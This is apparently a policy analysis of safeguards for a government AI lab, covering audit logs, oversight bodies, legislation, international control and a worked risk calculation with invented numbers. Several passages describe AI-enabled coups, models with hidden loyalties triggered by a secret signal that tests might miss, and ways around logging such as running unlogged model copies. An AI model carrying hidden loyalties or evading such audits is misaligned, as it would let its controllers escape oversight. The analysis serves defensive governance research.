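Hardly anyone can cut off a government the way a company can close a customer's account. A safeguard on a government AI lab needs someone who can find out when officials break it and enforce it against them. Evidence that a similar control has caught abuse before also counts in a safeguard's favour. The table applies these tests to the main proposals.

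| Safeguard | Main target | Who can enforce it | Does secrecy defeat it? | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits, two-person approval, protected logs | Insider abuse | The agency | No | Audits exposed four NSA cases in the year they happened |
| Written bans on certain uses | Agency misuse | The president, or judges if the ban is in a statute | Often | FBI staff broke a search rule on a large scale |
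| Inspectors general | Insider abuse and agency misuse | The inspectors, unless a president dismisses them | Partly | The NSA's inspector confirmed 12 abuses |
| Courts and legislative committees | Agency and state misuse | Judges and legislators | Often | Mixed |
| Several independent suppliers | State misuse | The suppliers' owners | Partly | Anthropic's refusal made a Pentagon demand public |
| Models that refuse illegal orders | All three | Whoever trains the model | Yes, if outsiders cannot test it | Claude refused some officials and helped others |
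| Access shared among branches of government | State misuse | The legislature and the courts | No | None for AI |
| Whistleblower protection | All three | Inspectors and courts | Partly | A 2019 complaint reached Congress |

### Checks on staff

Most employees who need a model's help with dangerous subjects need it with only one. A biodefence scientist could have a version that discusses anthrax but refuses to write hacking tools, and a military hacker could have the reverse. OpenAI already varies what GPT-6 Astra will do for different customers. Such limits would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, if he was guilty, because his job was to study anthrax. Nor would they have stopped the NSA staff who used their work search tools to look up their partners.

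A second person's approval is a better check on people like these. In June 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden had copied a huge number of secret files, the NSA's director told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. Applying such a rule to every model request would be unworkable, but few requests need it. If 10,000 officials each made 100 requests a day, and one request in 1,000 involved a dangerous capability, colleagues would have to review 1,000 requests a day. At five minutes each, that would take about ten full-time reviewers. They should come from another unit, since Peter Williams's subordinates at Trenchant could hardly have refused their general manager.

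Software can make it obvious when someone tampers with a log, as Schulte did. It computes a short fingerprint for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If a court or an inspector receives the newest fingerprint every hour, the agency can't rewrite the log without creating a mismatch with the fingerprints held outside. The recipient would not learn what anyone had asked, because in practice nobody can work back from a fingerprint to the text.

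A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has altered the record, but the record may still be incomplete. An administrator could run a second copy of the model on a computer that keeps no log. Agencies might also use a feature that the log doesn't cover, as they reportedly did with filters on Section 702 messages. Inspectors would need to know where every copy of the weights is and compare each machine's computing time with the requests it recorded.

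An agency has good reason to enforce controls such as required approvals and logging on its employees, because a dishonest employee harms the agency too. These controls protect much less against misuse ordered by the agency's leaders, who appoint the approvers and run the log. For example, the crews who handle American nuclear weapons work in pairs, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

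### A safety plan for a single national project

The most detailed published plan for a government lab is Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). She assumes that the US government has taken direct control of efforts to build AGI, and takes no position on whether it should. She says the project should have four priorities but lists only three. It should keep assessing how hard it is to make powerful AI behave as intended, stay willing to abandon the race if that proves too hard, and plan from the beginning for what the country would do with AGI. She then proposes seven safety features, some of which would also help against deliberate misuse.

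| Feature | What it involves | Value against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, when training passes set levels of computing power, and when a model shows a listed ability; staff get a formal dissent channel | Dissent could expose an improper order |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and longer halts need senior approval | Small, because people can misuse a finished model |
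| Board oversight | Civilian experts can approve or reject training and internal use, under powers granted by Congress | Large in principle, but the board judges only technical safety |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team audits the project, perhaps under a special inspector general, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Large, if auditors can read users' requests |
| Intelligence and scenario planning | A separate office tracks rivals and prepares for crises, including stolen weights and a coup by people inside the project | Preparation for the worst case |
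| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | Indirect |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI systems get and how far they may speed up research | Keeps human colleagues involved |

She gives practical details for some of these. Anyone who wants a halt would need to contact only one designated person, who would have no dealings with the model, so that the model could not talk that person out of stopping. The dissent channel would follow the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A representative could speak for the dissenter, who would stay anonymous and could appeal.

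The board would resemble the one that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five experts to the nuclear board, no more than three of them from one party, and the Senate confirms them. That board can only make recommendations, but Hastings-Woodhouse wants hers to have a binding vote. Her board's members would stay out of strategic decisions, so they could reject a model they considered unsafe but could not reject a surveillance programme because they considered it improper. The paper does not cover the concentration of power, apart from the plan for an internal coup.

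A president might also dismiss board members who got in the way. Hastings-Woodhouse names the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as perhaps the closest precedent for binding authority, and in June 2025 Trump fired one of its Democratic commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Special inspectors general have a better record. The one who oversaw the 2008 bank rescue helped convict hundreds of people, but those were mainly bankers and fraudsters. No special inspector general has had to police a project that a president personally wanted to keep secret.

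### Written limits on agencies

Executive rules are easy to write and withdraw. In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security, known as NSM-25. It applied mainly to the government and not to private companies, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. A framework published with the memorandum barred agencies from, for example, using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

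On 5 June 2026, Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, which had been in force for about 19 months, and its associated guidance. NSPM-11 forbids national-security agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban adds little, because the law already forbids unlawful surveillance, and it does not cover personal data that agencies can legally buy. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance but gives nobody a right to sue over a breach. It also ordered a classified annex. The memorandum expressly allows agencies to develop AI themselves when commercial products are unsuitable, so a government lab would not need a new policy to begin work.

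EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's constitutional language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Two former officials are less hostile in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but warns that accountability through the chain of command works only if the people in it respect institutional checks. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum leaves open who decides what is lawful, and wants Congress to write the limits into law.

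Congress has written a limited safeguard into law for nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Trump could not cancel that policy by rescinding Biden's memorandum. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes apply to an agency that uses AI, just as they apply to one that uses a wiretap. For civilian bodies such as a benefits office, budget-office guidance from April 2025 requires testing, human oversight and a route of appeal when AI decisions seriously affect people, but a president could withdraw that guidance too.

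The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an agency or a contractor. The Act does apply if police later use the same system for ordinary law enforcement. A European lab that served only military and intelligence agencies would be exempt from almost all of the Act. Governments can stretch the term "national security", and Hungary defended its use of Pegasus spyware on those grounds.

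### Inspectors, judges and committees

Inspectors general work inside federal agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can demand records, and their staff can hold the clearances needed to read secret ones. However, the law lets the defence secretary stop an inquiry that touches on intelligence or operational plans if he explains why to Congress. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department, two likely homes for a government lab. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, which requires giving Congress 30 days' notice with reasons. She did not reinstate them, because he could have given notice and fired them again.

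That January Trump also removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. This left one member, too few for a quorum. In 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was illegal.

A president cannot dismiss federal judges, but secrecy keeps many cases from reaching them. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702, by five votes to four, because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government was collecting their own messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does review secret programmes, and it confronted the FBI over the FBI's searches. Yet from 2006 its judges repeatedly approved the phone-records programme, which the public learned about when Snowden leaked one of the orders. An appeals court heard arguments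 from both sides in public and ruled in 2015 that the statute had never authorised the programme.

Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records before the public did. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so without revealing secrets. Legislators cleared to know about a secret programme can cut its funding if they have a majority. A minority that objected to a secret AI programme would have trouble winning support, because it could not tell voters or most colleagues what the programme did.

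### Bills before Congress

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Adam Smith and Jack Reed are in line to chair the two armed services committees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the party's margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Incoming chairs have promised to investigate surveillance and government technology, but some are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

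The annual defence bill is harder to veto than a separate AI law. The full House had passed its version by mid-October, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill also reflects a year of open friction between lawmakers and the Pentagon (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Negotiators had not settled the final text in November (Defense Daily, *Industry Groups 'Urge' Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*).

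Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours much stricter AI rules, thinks there may be supermajorities for protecting AI whistleblowers, requiring incident reports to Congress and mandating "kill switches". Debate over these measures mostly concerns private companies, so Congress could pass all three without covering a government lab. Until it legislates, almost all the limits written specifically for AI in US national-security agencies are executive policy.

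### Remedies against a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, proposes safeguards that account for the possibility that the leader is breaking the rules. Developers would train models not to help anyone seize power illegally, audit them for hidden loyalties and protect them from tampering. They would also disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and share the strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would make these steps a condition of contracts or a legal duty, build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buy military AI from several suppliers. No one person would command enough military AI to carry out a coup. The paper advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to design any such project to resist coups.

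A model's refusals last only as long as the people who can retrain it want them to. NSPM-11 requires national-security AI to operate within the law and to be "steerable", so that officials can shape its internal behaviour towards their objectives. An agency could cite the legal requirement to justify training a model to refuse illegal orders, or the steerability requirement to justify removing its refusals.

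Congress could have its own testers check whether an agency's model refuses unlawful requests, such as planning the arrest of legislators before a vote. The testers would then take a fingerprint of the model's weights, which an inspector could later compare with the fingerprint of the model in use. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so the agency would have to submit each new version for testing. These tests would catch a model that someone had openly retrained, but might miss a loyalty that only a secret signal activates.

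The rule itself is also hard to write. South Korea's constitution gives the president the power to declare martial law, and Yoon claimed to be defending the state against its enemies. A model given only his version of events might have accepted it. A simpler rule, such as never helping to detain legislators or stop them voting, would sometimes block a lawful act, but it would not require the model to judge who was telling the truth.

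Sharing the model among the branches of government would do most to prevent exclusive access. Legislators' staff, the courts and the opposition would get it on the same day as the president's office. Congress has gained its own expertise before. It set up the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, after Nixon refused to spend money it had approved, and no longer had to rely on the White House for budget forecasts. Congress would need its own computers to run the model. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency staff had improperly accessed files on a CIA-supplied network that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's interrogation programme. Each new user adds some insider risk, although a few hundred would add little if the model already had 10,000 official users.

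The Pentagon has eight suppliers for its classified networks, so one company's hidden loyalty is unlikely to affect every system. But the suppliers' chances of refusing a government request are not independent, because Hegseth ordered the same "any lawful use" clause for every contract. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. After Anthropic refused, contractors grew wary but public use of Claude surged, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

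If the state built its own models, it could keep some of this variety by running rival labs. The United States founded the Livermore laboratory in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two still review each other's nuclear weapons. A rival AI lab might similarly notice a hidden loyalty in the other's model or a faulty test. But Livermore and Los Alamos answer to the same department, so neither is well placed to resist a president.

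All these remedies work only if leaders adopt them before being tempted to seize power. One reader of Forethought's coup report raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that leaders who take the danger seriously might "mitigate" it by putting their own allies in charge of the labs. Requiring the opposition's agreement to appointments would make that harder. A safety board's name is not evidence that it is independent.

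### Splitting control between countries

In *An international project to develop AGI*, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes dividing control among governments through a joint organisation modelled on Intelsat. Intelsat began running communications satellites in the 1960s, with the United States holding most of the votes. The founders of the new organisation would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract the work to one or more companies. Members would need the organisation's approval to train any model using more than a set amount of computing.

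The US would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and investors could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes. Ordinary matters would need a simple majority, so Washington could decide them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its behaviour, such as a ban on loyalty to any one country or person, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If all the shares carried votes, the US and the other founders together would have 67%, barely enough. The US could block any major decision, but a president could not make one alone.

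The plan backs up the votes with physical controls. The organisation would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, perhaps using a method that lets a set number of holders rebuild the weights but reveals nothing to a smaller group. Half the computing power would be in the US, and leaders of every founding country could use switches to shut down the data centres. MacAskill concedes that Washington might reject this, and mentions a milder version in which each country can destroy only its own chips. Splitting the weights protects them best in storage, because a data centre has to put them together to run the model, and the government that controls the territory could try to seize them there.

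MacAskill's support is tentative, and he calls the note a work in progress that he does not plan to develop further. He worries mainly that the arrangement would be very unusual, that its decisions might be slow and bureaucratic, and that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He has since become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks it more likely that an AI-driven surge in AI research would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI systems safe. The design would restrain an American president better than a purely national lab would. It would also give one organisation a monopoly on frontier training, and the public would get only the models that organisation chose to sell.

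### Staff who speak out

Whistleblowers exposed the Soviet biological programme only after leaving the country. A democracy can make reporting easier, but American protection is weakest where a secret lab would probably be. The main whistleblower statute for federal employees and the contractor law that Hastings-Woodhouse wants to strengthen both exclude the intelligence agencies. She points out that the contractor law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, which is hard to prove before an AI system has done any harm. She proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

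Intelligence staff can complain to an inspector general, who can send the matter to Congress. This route exposed a president's conduct in 2019. That August, an intelligence officer reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it, but Atkinson told the congressional committees that it existed, and they received it within weeks. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April over his handling of the complaint.

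As AI replaces staff, the lab could preserve witnesses by keeping a minimum number of people, from more than one unit, on any sensitive programme, even when a model could do all the work. This would look wasteful, so a leader trying to cut costs would have an innocent reason to drop it.

### Would these limits make the model useless in an emergency?

A commander under attack can't wait for a committee, but most of these safeguards don't delay a request. Logging runs in the background, inspectors work afterwards, and testers finish before anyone deploys the model. A second officer on the same shift can approve a dangerous request in a minute or two.

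Surveillance law provides for cases where outside approval would take too long. The US attorney general can authorise emergency wiretapping at once, and the government then has seven days to apply to the court. If the judge refuses, the tapping must stop and the government generally cannot use what it heard as evidence. A government model could have a similar override, which would unlock a restricted capability for 48 hours and immediately alert an inspector, a judge and the leaders of both parties. Secure channels can carry such alerts quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the government's system for urgent intelligence warnings, which in its first year cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

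Leaders can also prolong emergencies. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and later presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years. The override should therefore lapse unless someone outside the executive extends it. South Korea's legislature had a similar check on the executive, since it could end martial law by a vote.

A model can help intercept missiles without anyone overriding a rule against profiling opposition donors. A violent uprising at home is a harder case, because a government might legitimately want surveillance and troops, and a model with strict rules might refuse to help. Officials would then have to rely on the staff and tools they had before the model, and those staff could judge for themselves whether the uprising was real.

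## Do the added risks outweigh the ones removed?

Nobody has measured most of the quantities needed to answer this question, so any numerical answer is a guess. Calculating with guesses still shows which quantities matter most. In the example below, closing public access causes more deaths than it prevents. That result depends on a very small number, the extra chance each year that leaders with exclusive access cause a catastrophe.

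### A formula for each group of users

The same formula works for every group of people who can use a model:

*expected yearly harm = people with access × share who attempt serious harm × added chance of success from the model × harm per success*

Expected harm is an average, so an attack that has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would kill 100,000 people counts as 1,000 expected deaths a year, although in most years nobody dies. The third factor is the uplift. If an attacker would succeed once in 1,000 attempts alone and three times in 1,000 with a model, the uplift is 2 in 1,000.

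The comparison should leave out harm that would happen whether or not the lab restricts access. If a criminal loses access to Claude but does the same damage with an open-weight model, the restriction hasn't prevented any harm, and by late 2026 those models were only about half a year behind at hacking. Insider abuse counts as an added risk only where more officials get a model, or where officials get a stronger or less restricted one than they can already buy.

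Government leaders could do terrible things before language models existed, and they still could if the public kept its access. The risk added by restricting access is the increase in the probability of a catastrophe when nobody else has a model to match theirs. Restricting access could also take frontier models away from company executives, who might have abused them. The net change in risk is the increase from leaders minus the reduction from executives, and it could be negative.

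### A worked example with invented numbers

Every input in this table is invented. The figures are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to follow, and none is an estimate.

| Group | People with access | Share who attempt a mass attack each year | Added chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
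| Insiders | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Leaders | One government | 1 in 10,000, for attempt and success together | Included in the previous column | 10 million | 1,000 |

With a billion users, 100 people would try to carry out a mass attack each year. The model would give each of them an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which adds an average of one successful attack a century. At 100,000 deaths per attack, that is 1,000 expected deaths a year. If closing public access prevents only 60% of those deaths, because some attackers switch to open-weight models or find a way in, it saves an expected 600 lives a year.

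The insider row is based on the pessimistic assumption that each insider is 100 times as likely as an ordinary user to attempt an attack, and 100 times as likely to succeed because of the model. Even so, insiders add only 100 expected deaths a year, because there are so few of them. Leaders add another 1,000. The government-only arrangement therefore adds 1,100 expected deaths a year and removes 600, a net increase of 500.

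Closing public access saves lives overall only if the leaders' exclusive access adds less than 1 in 20,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. That threshold is the net 500 lives saved (600 minus the 100 insider deaths) divided by the 10 million people a catastrophe would kill.

The break-even point also depends on how many attackers find a substitute.

| Share of public harm that closure removes | Deaths prevented a year | Leaders' added yearly chance at which closure breaks even |
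|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 60% | 600 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 30% | 300 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10% | 100 | Zero |

If attackers can switch so easily that closure removes only 10% of the harm they do, the added risk from insiders alone cancels the benefit, and any added risk from leaders makes closure harmful overall. Even closure that removed all of that harm would not outweigh the added risks if the leaders' added chance of misuse were 1 in 10,000.

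The 1,000 deaths attributed to the public in the example happen to be close to a real forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's answers implied at least 1,200 extra deaths a year without safeguards, and about 100 with safeguards and DNA screening. Even if closure prevented all of those 100, the added risk from insiders in the example would cancel the benefit. Better safeguards on public models therefore weaken the case for restricting access to them.

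### Rare disasters and uncertain inputs

Closure looks much better if we count disasters instead of deaths. In the example, it cuts the yearly chance of a mass attack by the public by 0.6 percentage points. It adds 0.1 points of risk from insiders and 0.01 from leaders. It would therefore prevent more than five disasters for each one it caused, but a disaster caused by leaders would be 100 times as deadly.

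The policy would be hard to judge from experience. Over ten years, closure would cut the chance of at least one mass attack by the public or an insider from about 10% to about 5%. The chance that leaders caused a catastrophe because of their exclusive access would rise by 0.1%. After a decade with no attack or catastrophe, most people would conclude that closure had worked, and they could not observe the small added risk that made it a bad choice on these numbers.

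The example also uses a single value for each input, which can be misleading when people are very unsure. Suppose an analyst thinks the leaders' added chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, so the leaders would add about 5,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 1,000 if the analyst used the middle value of 1 in 10,000. Uncertainty about the public's chance of success can raise expected deaths in the same way, so uncertainty doesn't automatically favour one arrangement. It matters most for whichever input might be far worse than people think.

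### What a count of deaths leaves out

The calculation counts deaths, so it would leave out most agency misuse. The FBI's 278,000 improper searches of intercepted messages are not known to have killed anyone. Surveillance can also do harm without causing deaths, as when an informant stops calling a journalist because the police might be listening. An analyst can include such harms only by deciding how bad they are compared with death, and people will disagree about that.

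Another invented example shows how much that decision can matter. Suppose someone thinks that living in a police state takes away a tenth of the value of each year of life. In a country of 340 million people, that is a loss of 34 million years of life annually. If a typical death takes away 40 years of life, the annual loss equals about 850,000 deaths. Over 50 years, the police state would do as much harm as about 42 million deaths, more than four times the toll in the table, even if it killed no one.

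A yearly average also leaves out whether a country can recover from the harm. Countries recover from epidemics, but they might not recover from a dictatorship whose AI systems do the work of the soldiers and officials who could have turned against it. Wrongly restricting access would also be harder to correct than wrongly leaving it open. A government that left frontier models publicly available could restrict them later, though only after whatever harm had already happened, while one that had abused its monopoly would have little reason to reopen access.

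Multiplying the number of people by a rate per person works best when they act separately. A hundred attackers who don't know each other are unlikely to succeed on the same day. But leaders can send one order to every agency at once, and a hidden loyalty in a model would be in every copy the army and police were running, so the leaders' row has a single combined probability instead of a rate per person. Public misuse can also happen all at once, for example if someone publishes a reliable way around a popular model's safeguards.

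Government secrecy biases the evidence for the inputs. Anthropic alone published details of hundreds of malicious accounts in 2026, while governments classify their own operations. A Russian president did not admit that the military had caused the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk until 13 years after they happened. A table filled in from published cases would have plenty of evidence for the public's row and very little for the leaders'. A government lab would probably widen this gap, because its misuse would be secret and companies would no longer sell frontier models to the criminals whose accounts they now investigate.

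### How many people have states and other attackers killed?

Historical death tolls suggest that governments have done the most harm when they had the means. The political scientist R. J. Rummel coined the word "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents carrying out official policy. In *20th Century Democide*, he estimates that democide killed 262 million people from 1900 to 1999, about six times the number who died in combat in that century's wars.

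The total depends heavily on which deaths count as killings. Rummel's earlier figure was 174 million. He added 38 million for the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, which he had previously left out, and 50 million for deaths under colonial rule. These additions make up a third of the new total. Historians disagree about how many people died in the famine and how far Mao Zedong's government intended the deaths or knowingly let them happen.

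Rummel mostly combined other people's published estimates, which varied in quality. He called his figures for Mexico "little more than informed guesses". He put the Soviet toll at about 62 million, but historians using archives opened after 1991 have generally arrived at much lower totals. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff, who reviewed his 1994 book critically, contrasts his broad definition with the narrower definition of genocide. She also notes that other scholars hailed the book as a major contribution.

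The figures for other attackers are much smaller. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists a little over 400,000 deaths between 1970 and 2017, or between 8,000 and 9,000 a year. Rummel's total averages 2.6 million a year. Even if his total were ten times too high, governments would still have killed about 30 times as many people a year as terrorists did.

That database has problems too. It relies largely on news reports, it counts attackers who died in their own attacks, and its compilers lost most of the records for 1993. It also starts in 1970, after the worst of the century's state killing. But even after 1970, the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia killed well over a million people between 1975 and 1979, and extremists in charge of Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least half a million in 1994. Each death toll exceeded the database's 48-year worldwide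 total.

The gap shrinks if non-state killing includes ordinary murder. The United Nations estimated about 440,000 homicides a year from 2019 to 2021, so the total for a century is probably tens of millions. But few of those killers wanted to kill large numbers of strangers, so they are a poor guide to who would use AI for a mass attack.

Comparing all the harm done by states with all the harm done by everyone else can mislead in a more basic way, because governments will keep their armies and police whether or not the public can use frontier models. The history shows how much harm leaders could do if things went wrong, but it doesn't show how much exclusive access would add to the risk.

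Non-state groups have killed fewer people than governments partly because they lacked the ability. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but nobody fell ill because the strain was harmless. Two years later, its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. If a model helped groups correct such mistakes, past attacks would be a poor guide to what future ones could do. Governments have been limited by the number of people they need to carry out their orders, and AI could loosen that limit too.

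Most of the killing in Rummel's total took place under dictatorships or colonial rule. The clearest case of a democracy turning to mass killing is Germany, where Adolf Hitler was lawfully appointed chancellor in 1933 and his government murdered more than ten million civilians and prisoners. If there were about 35 democracies in an average year of the twentieth century, they had roughly 3,500 years of government between them. One case in 3,500 years is a crude starting point for the leaders' row, and it is compatible with a true annual rate anywhere from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 140,000.

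The break-even point of 1 in 20,000 is about a sixth of that historical rate. Given the example's other numbers, closing public access would cause more deaths than it prevented if exclusive access raised the rate by more than about a sixth. But Germany's democracy was only 14 years old and had been through a lost war and an economic collapse, and no long-established democracy has followed the same path. That suggests a lower rate for a country like the United States. Counting deaths in the colonies that democracies ruled would raise the rate.

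### How much would a monopoly add to the danger from leaders?

Most debate about government AI projects is over who should build the strongest models, and only some of it is about who should be able to use them. The disagreements still correspond to particular inputs in the formula.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on the coup report, think the added risk from leaders is probably the largest. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones and concludes that merging them would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Hadshar and Davidson hold this view very tentatively. They claim more strongly that nobody should be confident that a merger would be good.

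They give three reasons why power would concentrate. A single project would have no rival with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, since companies offer better products to more people at lower prices partly to keep up with competitors. Finally, it would be closer to the government, because the president can be closely involved with one project more easily than with five.

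A well-designed project could reduce these risks if it let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or if it faced limits on making money, lobbying and investing in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a project would follow such rules only as long as the policy lasted, whereas competing companies have to sell their models to survive. They had not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

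Hadshar and Davidson also question how much a merger would improve security, which affects the share of public harm that restricting access would remove. A single project could spend more on guarding its weights, but foreign spies would have a stronger motive to steal them and might start earlier. It could also be easier to attack if it had more staff and buildings than the separate projects would. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could protect several companies well enough by providing security or requiring it, though they say they are not experts on this.

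They also weigh risks other than misuse. A merger might reduce the pressure on American companies to race each other and neglect safety, or it might make China speed up. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at under 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thought the chance was much higher could agree with them about leaders and still prefer a single project, if it seemed likely to be more careful. They say they would change their minds if a merged project were the only way to keep the weights safe, or if regulation could not restrain the race between companies.

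The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any public stake in AI companies, including profit-sharing. In June 2026 its analyst Adam Thierer argued that state control would lead to censorship, surveillance and favouritism, and that competition between models protects the public from concentrated power. He quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warning that nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion". If Thierer is right, the leaders' added chance of doing harm in the formula should be higher, though most of the harm he describes is to speech and would not be included in a count of deaths.

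Thierer's evidence is mixed. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, which shows that officials will use ownership for political ends. But he also cites threats by the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage. Those broadcasters were private, so the government could pressure them over speech without owning them. If it can do the same to private AI developers, public ownership would add less risk than he suggests. He also doesn't weigh the biological and cyber attacks that restricting access might prevent.

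### Are company executives the greater danger?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will take charge of developing AI much smarter than people. He expects this to happen through arrangements like those between the Pentagon and Boeing, or through a joint venture, with a core team of a few hundred researchers working at a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast but also calls it the only sane option.

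Aschenbrenner thinks the main danger from leaders is at the companies, where a chief executive with such a system could overthrow the US government. If so, moving control to the state would reduce the risk from leaders. He also says that AI companies don't vet their staff, so the comparison should include the risk from their insiders. And he expects spies to steal the weights of any private company's model, giving it to dozens of hostile states. If he is right about theft, public access is only one way dangerous people would get the model, and better security would prevent more harm than closing accounts.

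He trusts the state because courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept the American military in check. He writes that the army could already seize power, and nobody tries to prevent this by letting private companies have nuclear weapons. This is a strong argument against leaving a decisive weapon with a chief executive whom only a company board can restrain. He points out that the special governance structures at AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

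But advanced AI might replace the people a president needs to govern a country, which nuclear weapons can't do. Aschenbrenner himself notes that an executive's coup would not need the cooperation of the company's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose generals commanded AI-controlled forces would not need the cooperation of ordinary soldiers either, which weakens the check Aschenbrenner relies on most.

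His plan would close public access only temporarily. The government would keep the military uses, but he expects private companies to develop civilian ones once the most dangerous period has passed, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build airliners. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner's political forecast has mostly not come true so far. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by 21 May 2026 most of the technical predictions it examined had come true or were on track. However, the companies had not merged, and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. Some of the deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so the forecast could still come true. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according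 to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, but he thought nationalisation unlikely on the current path.

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, also thinks the people who own AI companies are the danger. His October 2026 column calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. After readers took the column as a call for a bailout, Ackerman (2026) clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He calls nationalisation "a sovereignty question" and sees the Defense Production Act as the way to do it. In the formula, he puts a high value on the risk from company leaders, which public ownership would remove.

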